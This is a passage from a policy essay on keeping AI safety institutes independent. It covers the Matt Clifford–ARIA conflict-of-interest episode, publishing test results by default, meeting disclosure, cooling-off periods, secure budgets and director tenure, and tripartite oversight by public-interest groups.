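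That reply has merit, because the centre has a tiny budget and its reports are of little use if nobody with power reads them. The UK institute benefits from access to the Prime Minister, but Burnham made its November letter public, so MPs, companies and journalists could check whether the government acted on it. The US centre has moved closer to the White House while publishing less, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are following its advice or changing it.

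Legal efforts to learn about the government's AI testing framework have had little success. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

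### A former adviser joins Anthropic

Britain's main dispute about independence in 2026 concerned Matt Clifford, who moved between government and industry. Clifford had advised the Prime Minister on AI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. On 2 September Anthropic announced that he would become its managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. He planned to continue chairing ARIA.

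Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), calls the Anthropic job "a global lobbying role" and the combination "a clear conflict of interest", because much of ARIA's research involves AI. She asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having a person leave the room.

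The science minister's reply shows that officials had known about the job since 31 July and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Under these safeguards, Clifford would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and could not use ARIA's information to help the company. He decided to resign on 6 September. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) notes that Clifford described the resignation as his own choice, while the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out.

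Clifford stayed until 6 November under stricter rules. During that time, ARIA could not form partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the government every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. There is no public evidence that he misused either position. But even when everyone followed the rules, they prevented an agency that funds AI research from working with one of the leading AI companies.

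In the letter, the minister never directly answers Onwurah's question about conflicts that are too serious to manage. Leaving the room may be enough for a part-time adviser on one project, but probably not for the chair of a research agency, whose job includes deciding what the agency should do next. The safeguards also dealt mainly with ARIA. Clifford would still know what he had learned in Downing Street about how ministers make decisions on AI, which is valuable to a company that wants to influence them.

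ARIA is not an AI safety institute, but an institute's director could easily receive a similar offer. Officials had a month to consider Clifford's move before it became public, and Parliament then made the arrangement unworkable within a few days. Publishing the safeguards with the appointment would at least have let MPs judge them before the job began.

### Publishing by default

The most useful protection would be a legal duty to publish the main results of every test by a fixed date, perhaps 30 days after the model's release. Ministers or company executives could then no longer keep an unwelcome result secret by doing nothing. Congress could add this duty to the bill that would establish the US centre in law.

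The duty would need a narrow exception for details that would help an attacker. The institute would state publicly that it had withheld something and why, and a judge or security-cleared reviewer from outside the institute would check the decision. Every six months, the same person would review whether the details were still dangerous to release.

Publishing test results protects an institute best against political control, and it also makes it riskier for the institute to soften its findings to please a developer. It takes little extra time, because the institute has to write the report anyway. The bigger drawback is that companies become less candid. Adan and colleagues warned that companies might be less willing to sign voluntary agreements if they knew that test results would be shared more widely. An institute could reduce this problem by publishing its own results but keeping confidential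 any documents a company lends it.

An institute should settle the terms on which companies share documents before it receives any. In 1992, a public-interest group lost a federal appeals case seeking reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a US industry body. The court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keep the reports secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them. A company that shares documents with an institute on similar terms may later be able to keep them from the public.

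### Meetings and job moves

Records of meetings make lobbying easier to see. Because the European Commission registers meetings, Wei and colleagues could report that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior Commission members held in 2023. Institutes could also publish the date, attendees and subject of each meeting.

An institute's rule for disclosing meetings with companies should treat engineers and lobbyists differently. If its researchers talk to a developer's engineers every week about unrepaired weaknesses, a detailed public record would help attackers and make the engineers more guarded, so the institute should only publish the number of meetings each quarter. It should disclose meetings with a company's policy staff or executives within days, with a summary of what the company asked for. This would take an official a few minutes per meeting. The benefit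 is modest, since lobbyists can have the same conversation at an unrecorded dinner, and most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would be enough.

An institute could require staff who tested a developer's models to wait six months before joining that developer or a direct rival. Existing restrictions mainly cover lobbying. American law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, and British rules can impose a ban of up to two years. These rules do not stop a researcher from moving within days from testing a company's safeguards to designing them.

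By METR's faster estimate, the length of tasks that models can complete would roughly triple in six months, so much of what the researcher knew about a company's safeguards would be out of date. That makes the wait effective, but the researcher also falls behind. Institutes already pay less than developers, and the wait might lead good candidates to refuse to join.

Paying people while they wait would help. If ten senior researchers earning £120,000 each left the UK institute for developers every year, six months' pay for all ten would cost £600,000, less than 1% of the institute's annual budget. For five researchers earning $150,000 each at the US centre, it would cost $375,000, nearly 4% of the centre's much smaller budget. An institute could waive the wait for people who never saw confidential information.

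These measures would do little about a shared outlook. Longer waits might make it worse, if people with industry experience stopped applying and the institute had to rely more on what companies told it. Hiring people from medicine, aviation safety or consumer protection would bring different habits of thought, though they would need time to learn the technology.

### Secure money and a secure director

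An institute that has to ask for money every year has a reason to please whoever approves it. A budget fixed for five years would weaken that pressure, but the government would be less able to move money when priorities change. The five-year budget should therefore cover core staff and leave new projects to annual decisions.

If an institute takes money from companies, a compulsory levy on large AI developers would be safer than donations, which a company can stop at any time. American nuclear companies pay for nearly all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget through compulsory fees, and a company cannot reduce its fee because it disliked an inspection. The fees do not protect the commission from politicians, though, because Congress still decides how much the agency can spend.

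A secure budget does little to protect an institute's independence if a minister can dismiss its director after four days. A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct or incapacity, would help. Britain could do this by statute, but it would be harder in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president must be able to dismiss the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Congress could instead require the administration to explain a dismissal publicly within a week. A protected director would also be harder to remove for incompetence, which is a serious drawback in a field where a slow year does so much damage.

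### Giving public-interest groups a place

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explain in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that the conditions that best help officials and companies cooperate also make capture easier. Cooperation works best when the same people meet repeatedly, trust each other and have some freedom to make deals. Replacing the officials every year would reduce the risk of capture, but it would also destroy much of the cooperation.

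Their solution, "tripartism", is to add a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same right to take the company to court. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the officials.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an institute stays silent about a serious weakness because it doesn't want to upset a developer. If a public-interest group has the same information and also has a 20% chance of staying silent, the chance that both stay silent is 4%, provided their reasons are unrelated. If the group gets its money from the same companies, or its staff come from the same small circle of AI researchers, the chance could remain close to 20%.

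An AI safety institute could not adopt the whole plan. It has no right to take developers to court, so it could not share that right. Developers would also be reluctant to show unreleased models to campaigners, some of whom want such models banned. A more practical version would give three or four security-cleared people from outside groups access to the institute's reports and its correspondence with developers. They would see how severe each weakness is, but not the instructions for exploiting it. They could not veto a report, but could publish a dissent if they thought the institute had been too lenient with a company or given in to a minister.

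Including members from outside the field would be the best protection against a shared outlook, because somebody from a patients' group or a trade union might ask why a two-day jailbreak counts as a success. It would also reduce speed and candour the most, since clearing new members takes months and engineers may say less when they know a critic will read their messages. The institute could limit the delay by giving the group five working days to comment on a report and publishing on time regardless.

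The group could also be captured. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that many interests besides AI companies would try to influence a central regulator, including lawyers, media companies and others whose income AI threatens. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted different groups to compete for the role, so that a group could lose it by becoming too friendly with the industry. For an institute, this could mean three-year terms, public disclosure of each group's funders, and selection by a parliamentary committee instead of the minister or the institute's director.
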